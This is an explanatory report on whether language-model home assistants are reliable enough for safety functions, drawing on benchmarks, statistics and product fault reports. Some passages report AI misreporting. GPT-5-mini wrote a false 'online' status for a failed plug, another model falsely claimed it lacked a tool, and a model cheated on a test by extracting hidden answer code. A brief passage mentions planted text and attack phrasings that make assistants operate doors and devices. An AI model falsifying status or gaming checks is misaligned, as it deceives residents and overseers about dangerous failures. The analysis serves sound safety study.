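The snapshots contained six types of problem: faulty devices, safety hazards, physically impossible readings, conflicts between heating or cooling and conditions in the home, activity in an empty home, and combinations of dangers. Most models performed about equally well on all six, usually with F1 scores below 80%. The logs had nine types, including network failures and events in the wrong order, and some models' scores varied more between these types. Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker on safety hazards and on occupancy problems, which include cases where a resident may be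 incapacitated. DeepSeek-V3 was best at spotting faulty devices and worst on occupancy problems.

A fixed rule could act on some of the safety hazards, such as "gas detected", because they need no judgement. The study did not test fixed rules, so it cannot show whether a language model would do better.

Even when a model detected a problem, it often named the wrong device. Each answer was scored by dividing the number of devices the model correctly named by the number of distinct devices in either its list or the correct list. If only the gas detector is at fault and the model names the detector and the thermostat, it scores 0.5. The average was 0.300 for snapshots and 0.221 for logs. Explanations were somewhat better. GPT-5-mini, acting as the judge, accepted 74% of Gemini 3 Pro's explanations for abnormal snapshots. In a smaller trial, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the average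 F1 score to 80.8% for snapshots and 71.2% for logs.

The abnormal samples behind these results are artificial, and GPT-5 wrote some of the normal ones, which might partly explain why it flagged so few normal snapshots. Some labels are also debatable. In one published example, a kitchen tap reads "on" at 7:15, 8:41 and 10:11, and a sensor detects movement at the entrance at 8:49. The annotators concluded that the resident had gone out and left the tap running. But according to the log, the resident works from home, and three ordinary uses with missing "off" messages would produce the same readings.

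The results are also getting old, since the newest model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025. ClockBench, MeasureBench and the moving-gauge test likewise have no published results for the leading models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

### Why almost every break-in alert would be false

Half the samples in SmartBench are abnormal, but a real home is normal nearly all the time. Suppose a home camera records 100 events a day, such as a passing car, a cat or a delivery, and a language model judges whether each one is a break-in. If the model wrongly raises an alarm for 0.1% of them, the home gets about 36 false alarms a year.

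Suppose also that the home has one real break-in in 50 years and that the model catches 95% of break-ins. Over those 50 years, the household would receive about 1,825 false alarms and, most likely, one real one, so only about one alert in 1,900 would be real. Catching every break-in would improve this only to about one in 1,800, because the false alarms would remain. For half of the alerts to be real, the model could raise at most one false alarm per 1.9 million events.

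The household could limit the system to times when nobody is home. If that left five events a day, the model would raise about two false alarms a year, but that would still be about 91 false alarms for each real break-in. Averages can also hide clusters of false alarms. If the model mistakes a coat on a hook for an intruder tonight, it may well do so again tomorrow.

The same effect applies to the SmartBench scores. When GPT-5 flagged a snapshot as abnormal in the test, it was right 92.6% of the time. If only one snapshot in 1,000 were abnormal, as might happen in a well-run home, GPT-5 would be right about once in 80 alerts at the same error rates.

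### Separate limits for missed alarms and false alarms

Accuracy is almost useless for measuring how well a model detects rare dangers. In the break-in example, a program that never raised an alarm would be right about more than 99.9999% of events but miss every break-in. F1 scores also don't show whether a model tends to miss problems or raise false alarms. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had nearly equal F1 scores on snapshots (79.0% and 79.3%), but GPT-5 missed twice as many problems as Gemini 3 Pro, which raised five times as many false alarms as GPT-5.

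The limits on the two errors also need different units. A missed alarm counts against the probability of failure on demand, so its limit is a share of real emergencies. The burden of false alarms depends on how many the household gets in a year, which rises with every extra check. Making a model more sensitive usually reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, so a designer who limits only one error can meet that limit by letting the other grow.

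The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the alarms trigger. A mistaken phone message is a nuisance, although residents who receive many may start to ignore them. A false smoke alert that unlocks the front door creates a security risk, and a false gas alert that closes the valve can leave the home without heating.

If the hub asks the model once an hour whether to close the gas valve, and the household will accept one needless shut-off a year, the model can raise a false alarm in at most about 0.011% of its 8,760 yearly checks. It must also miss fewer than 0.2% of leaks, because the detector, hub, model and valve together may fail in at most one leak in 500. On SmartBench's snapshots, the lowest false-alarm rate was 5.5% and the lowest miss rate was 14.4%, and no single model achieved both. A model that watched only one gas reading would probably do better, but to meet both limits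 its false-alarm rate would have to be about 480 times lower than the best on SmartBench, and its miss rate more than 70 times lower.

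## How do language models fail when they send commands to devices?

A model that reads every sensor correctly can still send the wrong command. The hub in the illustrative home may accurately record that the front door is unlocked, but the model may then lock it an hour late, or leave it unlocked and report that it is locked. The danger depends partly on whether anything can detect the mistake in time. A fixed rule can reject a command for a device that does not exist, but it can't determine whether a resident who says "get the door" wants it locked or opened.

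This table sorts command failures by what could detect them.

| Failure | Illustrative example | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible command | Closing a gas valve in a garage that has none | The hub's list of devices and their limits |
| Valid command with the wrong meaning | Locking the back door instead of the front, in a home with two locks | A person who knows what the resident wanted |
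| Wrong time or order | Extending the bolt before the door has closed | A fixed rule, if someone has written down the right order |
| No action, then a claim of success | Announcing "locked" without sending a command | A comparison of the reply with the hub's log |
| Late action | Closing the gas valve after the gas has reached an explosive level | A timer, though by then the harm may be done |

Not every bad command is a mistake, since text that outsiders planted has also made assistants operate home devices.

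### What ordinary software can catch

Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (November 2026) give simple examples of impossible and misread commands in *Trail*. They set up a home with four devices: a light and a thermostat in the living room, a light on the balcony, and a lock on the front door. They gave seven requests to three versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All three correctly dimmed the balcony light to 50%. The table shows the other six requests.

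| Request | Correct response | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the bedroom air conditioner (there is none) | Refuse | Set the living-room thermostat to 24°C | Set the living-room thermostat to 26°C | Sent a command to a bedroom air conditioner |
| Set the balcony light to 150% | Refuse | 150% | 120%, with a syntax error | 100% |
| Turn off the light (there are two) | Refuse | Living-room light off | Living-room light off | Living-room light off |
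| Make it a bit warmer (now 21°C) | 22°C | 24°C | 22°C | 22°C |
| Living-room light on at 40, and 2 degrees cooler (now 21°C) | 40%, 19°C | Light on, 20°C | Light on, 18°C | Light on, 19°C |
| Good night, secure the front door | Lock | Malformed lock command | Malformed lock command | Unlock, then lock |

Models can respond to an impossible request with a valid command, which is harder to catch than an invalid one. The hub can reject the largest model's command for the missing air conditioner because it won't find the device. The two smaller models changed the living-room thermostat instead. Their commands would pass any check on devices and values, and the living room would end up at a temperature nobody had asked for. Similarly, a range check would block 150% for the balcony light but allow 100%, which is a guess at what the user would accept. That guess is harmless for a lamp, but a similar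 one for a water heater could scald someone.

Catching a bad command also leaves the task undone. If the hub rejects a malformed lock command, the door stays as it was, and someone has to tell the resident. The largest model's answer has a different flaw, which is that it unlocks the door before locking it. The lock supports both commands, and the door ends up locked if both work. But if the bolt jams after the first command, a door that may already have been locked stays unlocked all night.

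Masood and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should enforce device limits and command syntax, and that a system should decline a request it cannot resolve. Their own remedy, one of several kinds of command check, chooses from a list of the devices in the home. Their examples are only demonstrations, with one answer from each model, and newer models have replaced the family of small models they used.

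The same paper has a larger test, with 14,166 requests in 100 simulated homes. The researchers used GPT-5 to reword many of the requests, because the originals nearly always named the room, device and value. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer small model, got 78.8% of the original requests right but only 19.6% of those that stated only a goal. After further training on about 22,000 examples, it got 99.8% of the original requests and 77.1% of the goal-only requests right.

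This training did much less to teach the model when to refuse. The model should have declined 200 further requests because the description of the home hid or left out the ability the user wanted. The original model declined 12.5% of them and the trained model 24.5%. Both models got slightly under half of the requests right when the answer depended on a device's current setting. For example, a light's brightness can be raised by 20 points from 60% but not from 90%.

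### Explicit commands, vague requests and schedules

Two benchmarks with simulated homes show that larger models make fewer of these mistakes. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in a simulator that follows the Matter standard. The simulator has 17 types of device and updates temperature, light, humidity and air quality every tenth of a second, so a room cools gradually after a model turns on the air conditioner. It can also speed up time, which lets researchers see at once what a schedule would do later in the day.

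The benchmark has 600 episodes, 50 in each of 12 categories. The categories cover six kinds of request, each in a possible and an impossible version. A request is impossible if the device is missing, the device is already at its maximum, or the times contradict each other. The model then has to explain the problem. For requests that change something in the home, the simulator compares the result with the goal. It also checks that the model looked up the room before acting, so a lucky guess does not count. A language model graded the written answers, and its grades agreed well with human grades.

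The table gives success rates for three of the models, on possible requests and then on impossible ones.

| Request | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a reading or setting | 98% / 82% | 96% / 78% | 100% / 94% |
| Respond to a vague complaint | 44% / 44% | 60% / 56% | 80% / 50% |
| Carry out an explicit command | 84% / 88% | 76% / 72% | 86% / 92% |
| Act at a set time | 50% / 12% | 44% / 94% | 60% / 100% |
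| Act when another device finishes | 46% / 34% | 60% / 76% | 72% / 92% |
| Coordinate two running devices | 34% / 32% | 46% / 50% | 56% / 44% |

The best score Seo and colleagues report on possible explicit commands is 88%, from Llama 4 Maverick, one episode more than GPT-5.1. They describe explicit control as reliable, and 88% is good for a research benchmark, but a safety function that failed on 12% of demands would not meet even SIL 1.

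Schedules were harder. GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before it answers, did better than GPT-4.1 on all three kinds of schedule and recognised every impossible request to act at a set time. It still failed 22 of the 50 feasible requests to coordinate two devices, such as making the dishwasher finish at the same time as the washing machine.

GPT-4.1 usually understood what people wanted when they made vague complaints such as "it feels sticky". The researchers attributed only 11% of its errors to misreading the goal, and 71% to operating the wrong device, sending the wrong command, or skipping a step such as turning the device on. When a user asked it to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that the kitchen didn't have, it ran the heat pump in the living room. GPT-4.1 is much more capable than the small models, but it made the same mistake they made with the bedroom air conditioner.

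*SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and four universities, covers larger homes and more ambiguous requests. It has 1,100 tasks and results for 13 models. Small homes average 5.5 devices and medium homes average 35, while the largest home has 135 devices in 31 rooms. To pass a control task, a model must put the right devices in the right state and leave all the others unchanged.

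Each model was tested in two ways. In one, it received a full description of the home and answered in a single step. In the other, it started with a list of rooms and devices and used tools to look up the rest and send commands, as a real assistant would. These are the scores of three leading models when they used tools.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explicit operation | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
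| Several devices or conditions | 84.4% | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| Ambiguous request | 92.0% | 91.3% | 84.7% |
| Automation that runs later | 64.0% | 68.7% | 49.3% |

Automation was the weakest of these tasks for all three models. The best result was 70.7%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro in a single step. To pass, a model had to get both the trigger and the action right. Trigger errors are easy to overlook because the rule may look sensible and the device may work whenever someone tries it by hand.

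Models handled ambiguous requests much better when they had tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 61.3% to 91.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 72.7% to 92.0%. Someone who says that the dining room "feels like a steamer" might want the air conditioner, a fan or an open window. A model with tools can look up which of these the dining room has and what is already running. If the choice is still unclear, it can ask the user.

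Models differ in how readily they ask questions before acting. In the single-step tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted in 46 tasks where it should have asked a question, and asked in 14 where it should have acted. GPT-5.4 acted wrongly in 25 tasks and asked needlessly in 60. Needless questions may be the more annoying error when the device is a lamp, but they are much the safer error when it is a front door, because a model that acts when it should ask will sometimes unlock the door for no reason.

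Having more devices in a home hurt performance most on requests that involved several of them. With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 95.2% of these requests in small homes and 74.0% in the largest, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 80.8% to 14.0%. On single explicit operations, Gemini fell only from 96.0% to 93.3%. A household that tries an assistant on one device at a time could therefore greatly overestimate its reliability.

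In some SMH-Bench failures, the model did too little or nothing at all. One model chose the correct water heater and operation but supplied only one of three required settings, so the simulator rejected the command and the water stayed cold. Another task called for a rule to turn on the stair and corridor lights when someone walked by. The model looked up the sensors and asked for confirmation but never created the rule. In a third task, the model had ten tool calls to prepare a room for guests. It used most of them to look up lights and ran out after adjusting one light, without changing the air conditioning or music.

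In the benchmark, missing changes in the home's device states made up 58.3% of the errors that the researchers classified for GPT-5.4 with tools. Any reply that claimed success on one of those requests would have been false, but the benchmark does not count how often models make such claims.

### Why a bad schedule goes unnoticed

Part of the difference between immediate and scheduled commands comes from feedback. When a model sends an invalid command in SimuHome, it gets an error message and can try again. More than 40% of the successful explicit-control episodes that Seo and colleagues analysed included such a recovery, so the models often found the right command by trial and error. Trial and error is acceptable for a fan but less so for a lock, because a wrong attempt could be a valid command to open the door.

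The simulator's scheduling tool gives no such feedback and confirms only that it has stored the commands. It does not check whether the commands will work, because the home may change before they run, and it sends the model no error if they fail. Seo and colleagues built it this way to match real smart-home platforms.

Suppose a resident of the illustrative home asks the model at nine in the evening to lock the door at eleven. The model schedules the command, the hub accepts it, and the model replies that the door will lock as requested. If the bolt jams at eleven, the resident is already in bed and may not find out, because the model sent its reply two hours earlier.

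Seo and colleagues tried several ways to help GPT-4.1 recover. When they told it to review its schedule before and after the commands ran, it corrected at most 18.5% of its failures in tasks that depended on another device finishing, and none in tasks that coordinated two devices. When the system reported failed commands to the model immediately, it recovered in 55% to 67% of cases. Seo and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because a real home cannot detect every failure as it happens. A partial version seems feasible for some devices, such as a lock that senses its own bolt and could report that it is still open a minute after it should have locked.

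Further training on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1 only partly helped two open models. Both got better at recognising impossible requests, in one category by 26 percentage points, but neither improved at coordinating two devices. A model can learn from examples to look for a device before promising to use it, but it has to work out the times in a schedule afresh for each home because they differ.

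### When the right command comes too late

GPT-5.1 scheduled actions better than GPT-4.1 but took roughly three to five times as long to handle requests. It averaged 135 seconds to schedule an action for when another device finished, compared with 29 seconds for GPT-4.1. The extra 106 seconds hardly matter for an action an hour away. But GPT-5.1 was also slower to carry out explicit commands, averaging 79 seconds against 23 for GPT-4.1.

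If a resident smells gas and asks the assistant to close the valve, 79 seconds is within the ten minutes available in the illustrative kitchen, but it would be far too long if a machine were pulling in someone's sleeve.

A small model can be much quicker than GPT-5.1. In Masood and colleagues' test, the trained Qwen3.5-4B typically answered in about half a second on a single graphics card, but its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 69.8% when the researchers changed the homes and the wording. The two models' times are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.1 looked up devices and sent commands in several steps while the small model gave one answer. Still, the difference suggests that designers who want an assistant to check its work will have to accept some delay.

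How much delay is acceptable depends on the device. A three-second delay is harmless for a bedroom light, but a robot arm that stops three seconds late may already have hit someone. GPT-4.1 scored 44% on possible vague complaints, partly because it set lights to fade in over two or three seconds when its instructions called for an immediate change. The simulator measured the brightness straight away and recorded a failure. When the lights were allowed three seconds to change, the score rose to 62%.

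### Moving robots

*Butter-Bench* (2025), by the company Andon Labs, tested how well language models could control a robot vacuum to do household errands, such as delivering butter to someone. The models chose high-level actions and did not have to control fine movements. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%. The models struggled most with planning multi-step routes and with social cues. Models trained specifically for robotics did no better than general-purpose ones.

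This small test used one slow, light robot and models from 2025. It matters because a command to a robot is harder to check than a command to a lock. "Go to the kitchen" can be valid, correctly understood and on time, yet still be dangerous if a toddler is sitting in the doorway.

### Restoring a home after a power cut

All these tests start with a working home. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (November 2026) examined what models do when much of the home has failed. They connected nine models to a running copy of Home Assistant with simulated devices and gave each model more than 90 tools. Each run began with four hours' warning of a power cut, one hour's warning, or none. The model had to prepare the home, manage it on an electric car's battery, and repair it once the power returned.

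After the outage, each device randomly came back in its earlier state, switched off, reset, wrongly set or unavailable. The researchers told the model to return every device to its earlier state, starting with the critical ones. They ran every combination of model and warning time 15 times with their own instructions and 15 times with a version that software had rewritten to improve results, for a total of 810 runs.

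With the original instructions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired 96% of the faults, Qwen3.8-27B 94%, GPT-5-mini 81% and GPT-5-nano only 20%. Qwen3.8-27B can run on a home computer, so it could keep working if the internet connection also failed. All the runs used the same test home, so the scores may not carry over to homes with other devices.

A model that was good at repairs did not necessarily keep critical devices powered during the outage. These were mainly high-power devices such as heating, but also included medical equipment such as CPAP machines, which help people breathe in their sleep. Qwen3.8-27B met 84% of their power demand, the lowest share of the nine models. With the rewritten instructions, it saved more of the car's battery for a possible evacuation but met only 62% of that demand. Six of the nine models showed this trade-off, so a change that makes a model better at one goal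 can make it more dangerous in another respect.

Some errors involved order and priority. Every device was labelled critical or non-critical, yet several models dealt with non-critical devices first. GPT-OSS-20B switched off a refrigerator marked as critical, which could have spoiled the food inside. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed a correct rule against charging the car while the car was powering the house, but kept following it after mains power returned, when the rule no longer applied.

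In other runs the models did not act. GPT-OSS-20B received four hours' warning of an outage and reported that nothing was wrong. The larger GPT-OSS-120B recommended charging the car, then falsely claimed that it had no tool for this. GPT-5-nano treated a disaster alert as a software fault and began writing a bug report. The researchers took these examples from the models' logs and did not say how common each type of failure was.

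*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, gives reason for caution about the repair scores. It compared models' commands with a list of correct ones, using an F1 score that penalizes both missed and unnecessary commands. The best result on requests involving several devices was 89.9%. On 25 failure-recovery cases, which included power cuts, network faults and threats to life, the averages ranged from 33% to 49%. With so few cases, each average is uncertain by roughly 5 to 10 points. These figures and the 96% measure different things, since a model can repair a device with commands that are not on the list. But the earlier study also covered a wider range of emergencies, and a model that does well after a power cut may do badly when two sensors disagree.

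### A false record of a working device

In the most worrying failure in the power-cut study, a television's smart plug did not reconnect when the power came back, and Home Assistant correctly listed it as unavailable. GPT-5-mini tried to repair the plug and failed. It then published a message that the plug was "online" over MQTT, the messaging system the devices used to report their condition. Home Assistant updated its record, and the model treated the updated record as proof that the plug was working.

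After an ordinary failed repair, the plug still shows as unavailable on the resident's screen, and an automation can send an alert. Here the model's message removed that evidence of the failure, so any person or software relying on the record would get the wrong answer. Asking the model to check its work would not help, because the check would find the false message.

Suppose the device were the gas detector in the illustrative home, and it went offline once every ten years. If a resident always noticed and fixed it within a day, it would be out of service about 0.03% of the time. If the hub instead wrongly showed it as online, and only a yearly test could reveal the fault, each failure would last six months on average. The detector would then be out of service 5% of the time, which is 25 times the PFD of 0.002 allowed for the whole gas function.

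Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez interpret the incident as evidence that the model was willing to take unsafe shortcuts to reach a goal. The log is also consistent with the model mistaking the status message for a way to reconnect the plug. Knowing which explanation is right would help predict what the model would do elsewhere, but the resident would be equally misled in both cases. The model could mislead the resident only because it could write to the same channel that devices used to report their condition. The system's design is therefore partly at fault, and a more accurate model with the same access could still cause this failure.

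### What owners of home assistants have experienced

People have used Gemini for Home on real devices since it launched in October 2025, according to T3's *This Google Home update just made Gemini more reliable*. Most of what is publicly known about its faults comes from Google's lists of fixes and the press coverage of them.

Several of these faults resemble the benchmark failures. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini for Home si aggiorna*, citing Google's list of 29 October 2026, reported that if Gemini was asked to change the volume of a speaker in another room and could not find it, it could change the volume of the speaker the person was talking to. As with the missing air conditioner, the result was a valid command to a different device. Gemini could also change the wrong timer, such as an ordinary one instead of a sleep timer, according to menow.fr's *Votre enceinte Google répond sans raison ?*.

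Other commands appeared to succeed but had no useful effect. Some alarms were set correctly, but their volume had dropped to zero, so they seemed fine until they failed to wake anyone. Keverenge reported in November that, in rare cases, Gemini had not set a sleep timer at all.

Google has released fixes steadily. An update in early September addressed alarm problems (Schoon, 2026, *Google Home update fixes alarms, improves media & smart home voice controls*). Another at the end of that month improved the assistant's hearing in noisy rooms and its response times (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms*). A mid-October update improved the handling of voice commands and sped up local control of some Matter devices (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop*). The late October update was also meant to stop Gemini from responding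 that it had misunderstood commands nobody had given (Schenck, 2026, *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs*). By then, alarms needed another fix, for the volume fault.

Not all of these faults came from the language model. T3 described an app fault that left lights on at minimum brightness when someone moved their slider to 0%. The silent alarms may also have had an ordinary software cause. The cause matters when judging whether a better model would have prevented the problem.

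In a well-known complaint from late 2025, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, a smart-home reviewer at The Verge, wrote that Amazon's Alexa+ had not reliably run the routine for her coffee machine since she switched to it. This is an informed anecdote, but it covers only one machine in one household.

A list of fixes shows that a fault existed and that the company thought it worth repairing, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because it omits how many commands people gave and how many went wrong. TecnoAndroid repeated Google's claim that an earlier update made Gemini 40% faster, but that claim is about speed, not correctness. A systematic test would repeat the same commands on the same devices many times, before and after each update, and record what the devices did. Neither Google nor Amazon appears to publish such results.

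Complaints could make the assistants look worse than they are, because few people write to a company when a command works. But complaints also miss failures that users never notice, such as a front door that stayed unlocked all night, so they could instead make the assistants look better than they are.

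## Can testing show that a language model is reliable enough?

The number of trials a company would need to test its home assistant depends on the failure rate it wants to rule out, and safety functions would need many trials.

### How long a test without failures must be

Suppose a gas shut-off system has a probability p of failing on each demand. If the demands are independent, it gets through n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1, the system gets through ten demands about 35% of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence that p is below 0.1. It gets through 29 demands only about 5% of the time.

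Engineers often ask for 95% confidence. This means that a system with a failure probability of p or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time, so n must satisfy:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. This gives a simple rule:

number of demands without a failure ≈ 3 ÷ p

The same rule works for functions in continuous use, with hours in place of demands and the hourly rate of dangerous failures in place of p.

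| Claim, at 95% confidence | Test needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| PFD below 0.1 (the limit for SIL 1) | 30 demands |
| PFD below 0.01 (the limit for SIL 2) | 300 demands |
| PFD below 0.002 (the illustrative gas function) | 1,500 demands |
| PFD below 0.0001 (the limit for SIL 4) | 30,000 demands |
| Under 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour (the limit for SIL 1) | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| Under 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour (the limit for SIL 4) | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |

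The illustrative home has 0.05 leaks a year, so 1,500 real leaks would take 30,000 years in one home, or a year in 30,000 homes. A language model in the chain would need a longer test, because it gets only part of the 0.002 allowance. With a valve test every six months, the detector, hub and valve use 0.00175, leaving 0.00025 for the model. Testing the model against that limit would require 12,000 demands.

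One failure lengthens the gas test from 1,500 demands to about 2,370, and two lengthen it to about 3,150. A system that just meets its target will fail the original test 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a true PFD of about 0.00007, almost 30 times lower than the target.

Benchmarks are small by comparison. SimuHome, the simulated-home test, has 600 episodes. Passing all of them would show only that a model's failure rate is below 0.005, which is two and a half times the gas limit, and that bound would apply to 12 kinds of request combined. GPT-5.1 correctly answered all 50 answerable questions about readings and settings, but 50 successes rule out only failure rates above about 0.06.

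Testing can show that a system is unreliable much faster than it can show that one is reliable. A model that misses one leak in ten has a 95% chance of missing at least one of the first 29 leaks in a test.

### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Two papers from 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate the reliability that the most critical software needs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. By the rule above, showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

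Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways around this problem. Reliability growth models estimate a program's failure rate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but they still need too much testing. Running several separately written programs together would help if they failed independently, but nobody can confirm that they do by experiment at such low failure rates, because two programs failing together should be even rarer than one failing alone.

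In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also argued that requirements often lie near or beyond what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they recalled that the paper grew out of requirements for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

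A clean record also gives only limited confidence that a system will keep running without failure. Suppose an assessor starts with no view of a system's failure rate, treating every rate as equally likely, and then observes t hours without a failure. The chance that the system survives another T hours is then t ÷ (t + T). After one year without a dangerous failure, the assessor should give the system a 50% chance of surviving another year and about a 9% chance of surviving another ten.

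In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the scientifically justifiable levels of reliability "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The gas function's reliability target is far easier to test than an aircraft's. A laboratory could simulate 1,500 ten-minute leaks in 250 hours. For a household device, it is harder to determine whether those trials would be good evidence about real leaks.

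### Ways to shorten the test

Assessors rarely rely on testing alone. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that it could not fully verify the software. The paper recommends designing systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities nobody can measure accurately.

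Another answer is to count evidence from before the test, such as how carefully the developers worked. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini called for assessors to use this evidence more rigorously.

Conservative Bayesian methods offer one way to do that. The assessors state how confident they are in the system before testing and then assume the worst about everything else. Suppose they are 90% confident that the gas function's PFD is at most 0.0002, ten times better than its target. In the worst case that fits this belief, there is a 90% chance that the PFD is exactly 0.0002 and a 10% chance that it is just above 0.002. After n demands without a failure, the odds that the function meets its target are at least:

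9 × (0.9998 ÷ 0.998)ⁿ

About 415 demands raise these odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. The prior evidence therefore shortens the test by almost three-quarters. But if the assessors start with only 50% confidence, they need about 1,630 demands, slightly more than the simple rule requires.

It is unclear what would justify 90% confidence in a language model, because assessors can't review its parameters as they would ordinary code. A developer's good record with earlier models is some evidence, but a new model can behave differently.

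Records from many homes can supply more trials. A company with 30,000 homes like the one in the example could expect 1,500 leaks in a year. For a function in continuous use, 1,000 homes would accumulate 300,000 hours in under two weeks. During the trial, an ordinary detector can close the valve while the hub records what the model would have done, so nobody has to depend on an unproven model. The company still has to find out about leaks that the detector missed.

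Simulation is faster, but it covers only what the designers thought to include. A real leak might happen during a power cut, while a smoke alarm is going off and three people are shouting at the assistant. If 1% of real leaks involve circumstances missing from the simulation, and the model fails in all of them, the true PFD is at least 0.01, so the model could pass every simulated test and still miss its target by a factor of five.

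### When the test differs from real use

The 3 ÷ p rule holds only if the test demands are a random sample of the real ones. A laboratory can easily vary the concentration of gas, but a language model's output also depends on the words around the reading. One resident may say "I smell gas" and another "the kitchen stinks", and a test that uses only the first sentence doesn't measure the failure rate for the second.

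*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports how much the wording of instructions affects agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The researchers had GPT-4o write five new versions of each instruction with the same meaning. Many of the 15 models they tested were sensitive to the rewording, though the newest ones had generally improved a little. Most models handled tool timeouts and errors better than they handled reworded instructions. Problems with wording are easy to overlook because engineers are more used to testing for broken connections.

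Random testing can't show how often a model will fail under attack, because attackers choose their inputs. Suppose one phrasing in a million makes the model unlock the front door every time. A random test of 1,500 phrasings has only a 0.15% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it will succeed on every attempt. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, so a good score on their measures is not evidence that a model can resist them.

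A test also needs correct scoring. One of the two benchmarks in the Princeton study simulates an airline's customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If even 1% of the answers in a gas test's answer key were wrong, a perfect system would appear to fail five times as often as the target allows. An error in the key could also cause a dangerous failure to be scored as a success.

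Models can also exploit the way a test is scored. On its software tasks, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A test of smart-home repairs could give a false pass in a similar way. When GPT-5-mini published a false message that a smart plug was online, a scoring program that checked Home Assistant's record would have counted the plug as repaired.

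### Why zero randomness does not mean zero errors

Many language models have a temperature setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each piece of text. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring option. Even then, the model may not be as predictable as a fixed rule.

Setting a language model's sampling temperature to zero makes its answers more repeatable, including the wrong ones. If the model's most probable response to "gas detector: unavailable" is to report that there is no gas, it will give that report every time. Repeating the test 1,500 times would add almost nothing to the first result, so the designer would need to test the model on 1,500 different leaks.

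Setting a model's temperature to zero, to remove randomness, doesn't guarantee repeatability either. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it, and outcomes still varied. The reasoning models in the study had no temperature setting for users to change. Even at zero, answers can vary because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. That order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. If two words have almost equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

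### One model in thousands of homes

A test result applies to the version that the company tested. Any update that Google released in September and October 2026 could have changed how its home assistant behaved, even if the language model stayed the same. A year-long trial in 30,000 homes would therefore cover many versions. A company that uses another firm's model over the internet may not know when the model changes.

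A household can keep its model from changing by running a fixed copy at home. But the model's input still changes when someone buys a new lamp or renames a room, because the hub adds that information to the prompt. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time to find out whether reliability has declined.

Using one model in many homes also undermines the assumption of independent failures. If 100,000 homes like the illustrative one had 5,000 leaks a year between them, a PFD of 0.002 would leave about ten leaks a year unanswered. Failures caused by worn valves would be scattered across the year. But if a faulty update made every copy of the model ignore the gas detector, about 14 leaks a day would go unanswered until someone fixed it.

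If the fault lasted for the 17.5 hours a year that this PFD allows, it would also leave about ten leaks unanswered. Before the update, however, the fleet could have had a perfect record over thousands of leaks, none of which would have tested the new version.

Failures can also cluster by situation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports this pattern in GPT-5's results on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a laboratory builds 1,500 test leaks from 30 basic scenarios, with 50 small variations of each, the tests may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. Thirty successes would support only the claim that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.1.

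A second, different model could catch some of the first one's errors. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that using different versions of a program improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A benchmark score is usually an average, which can hide how often a model fails when it has to repeat a task. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without an error 82% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure falls to 36%.

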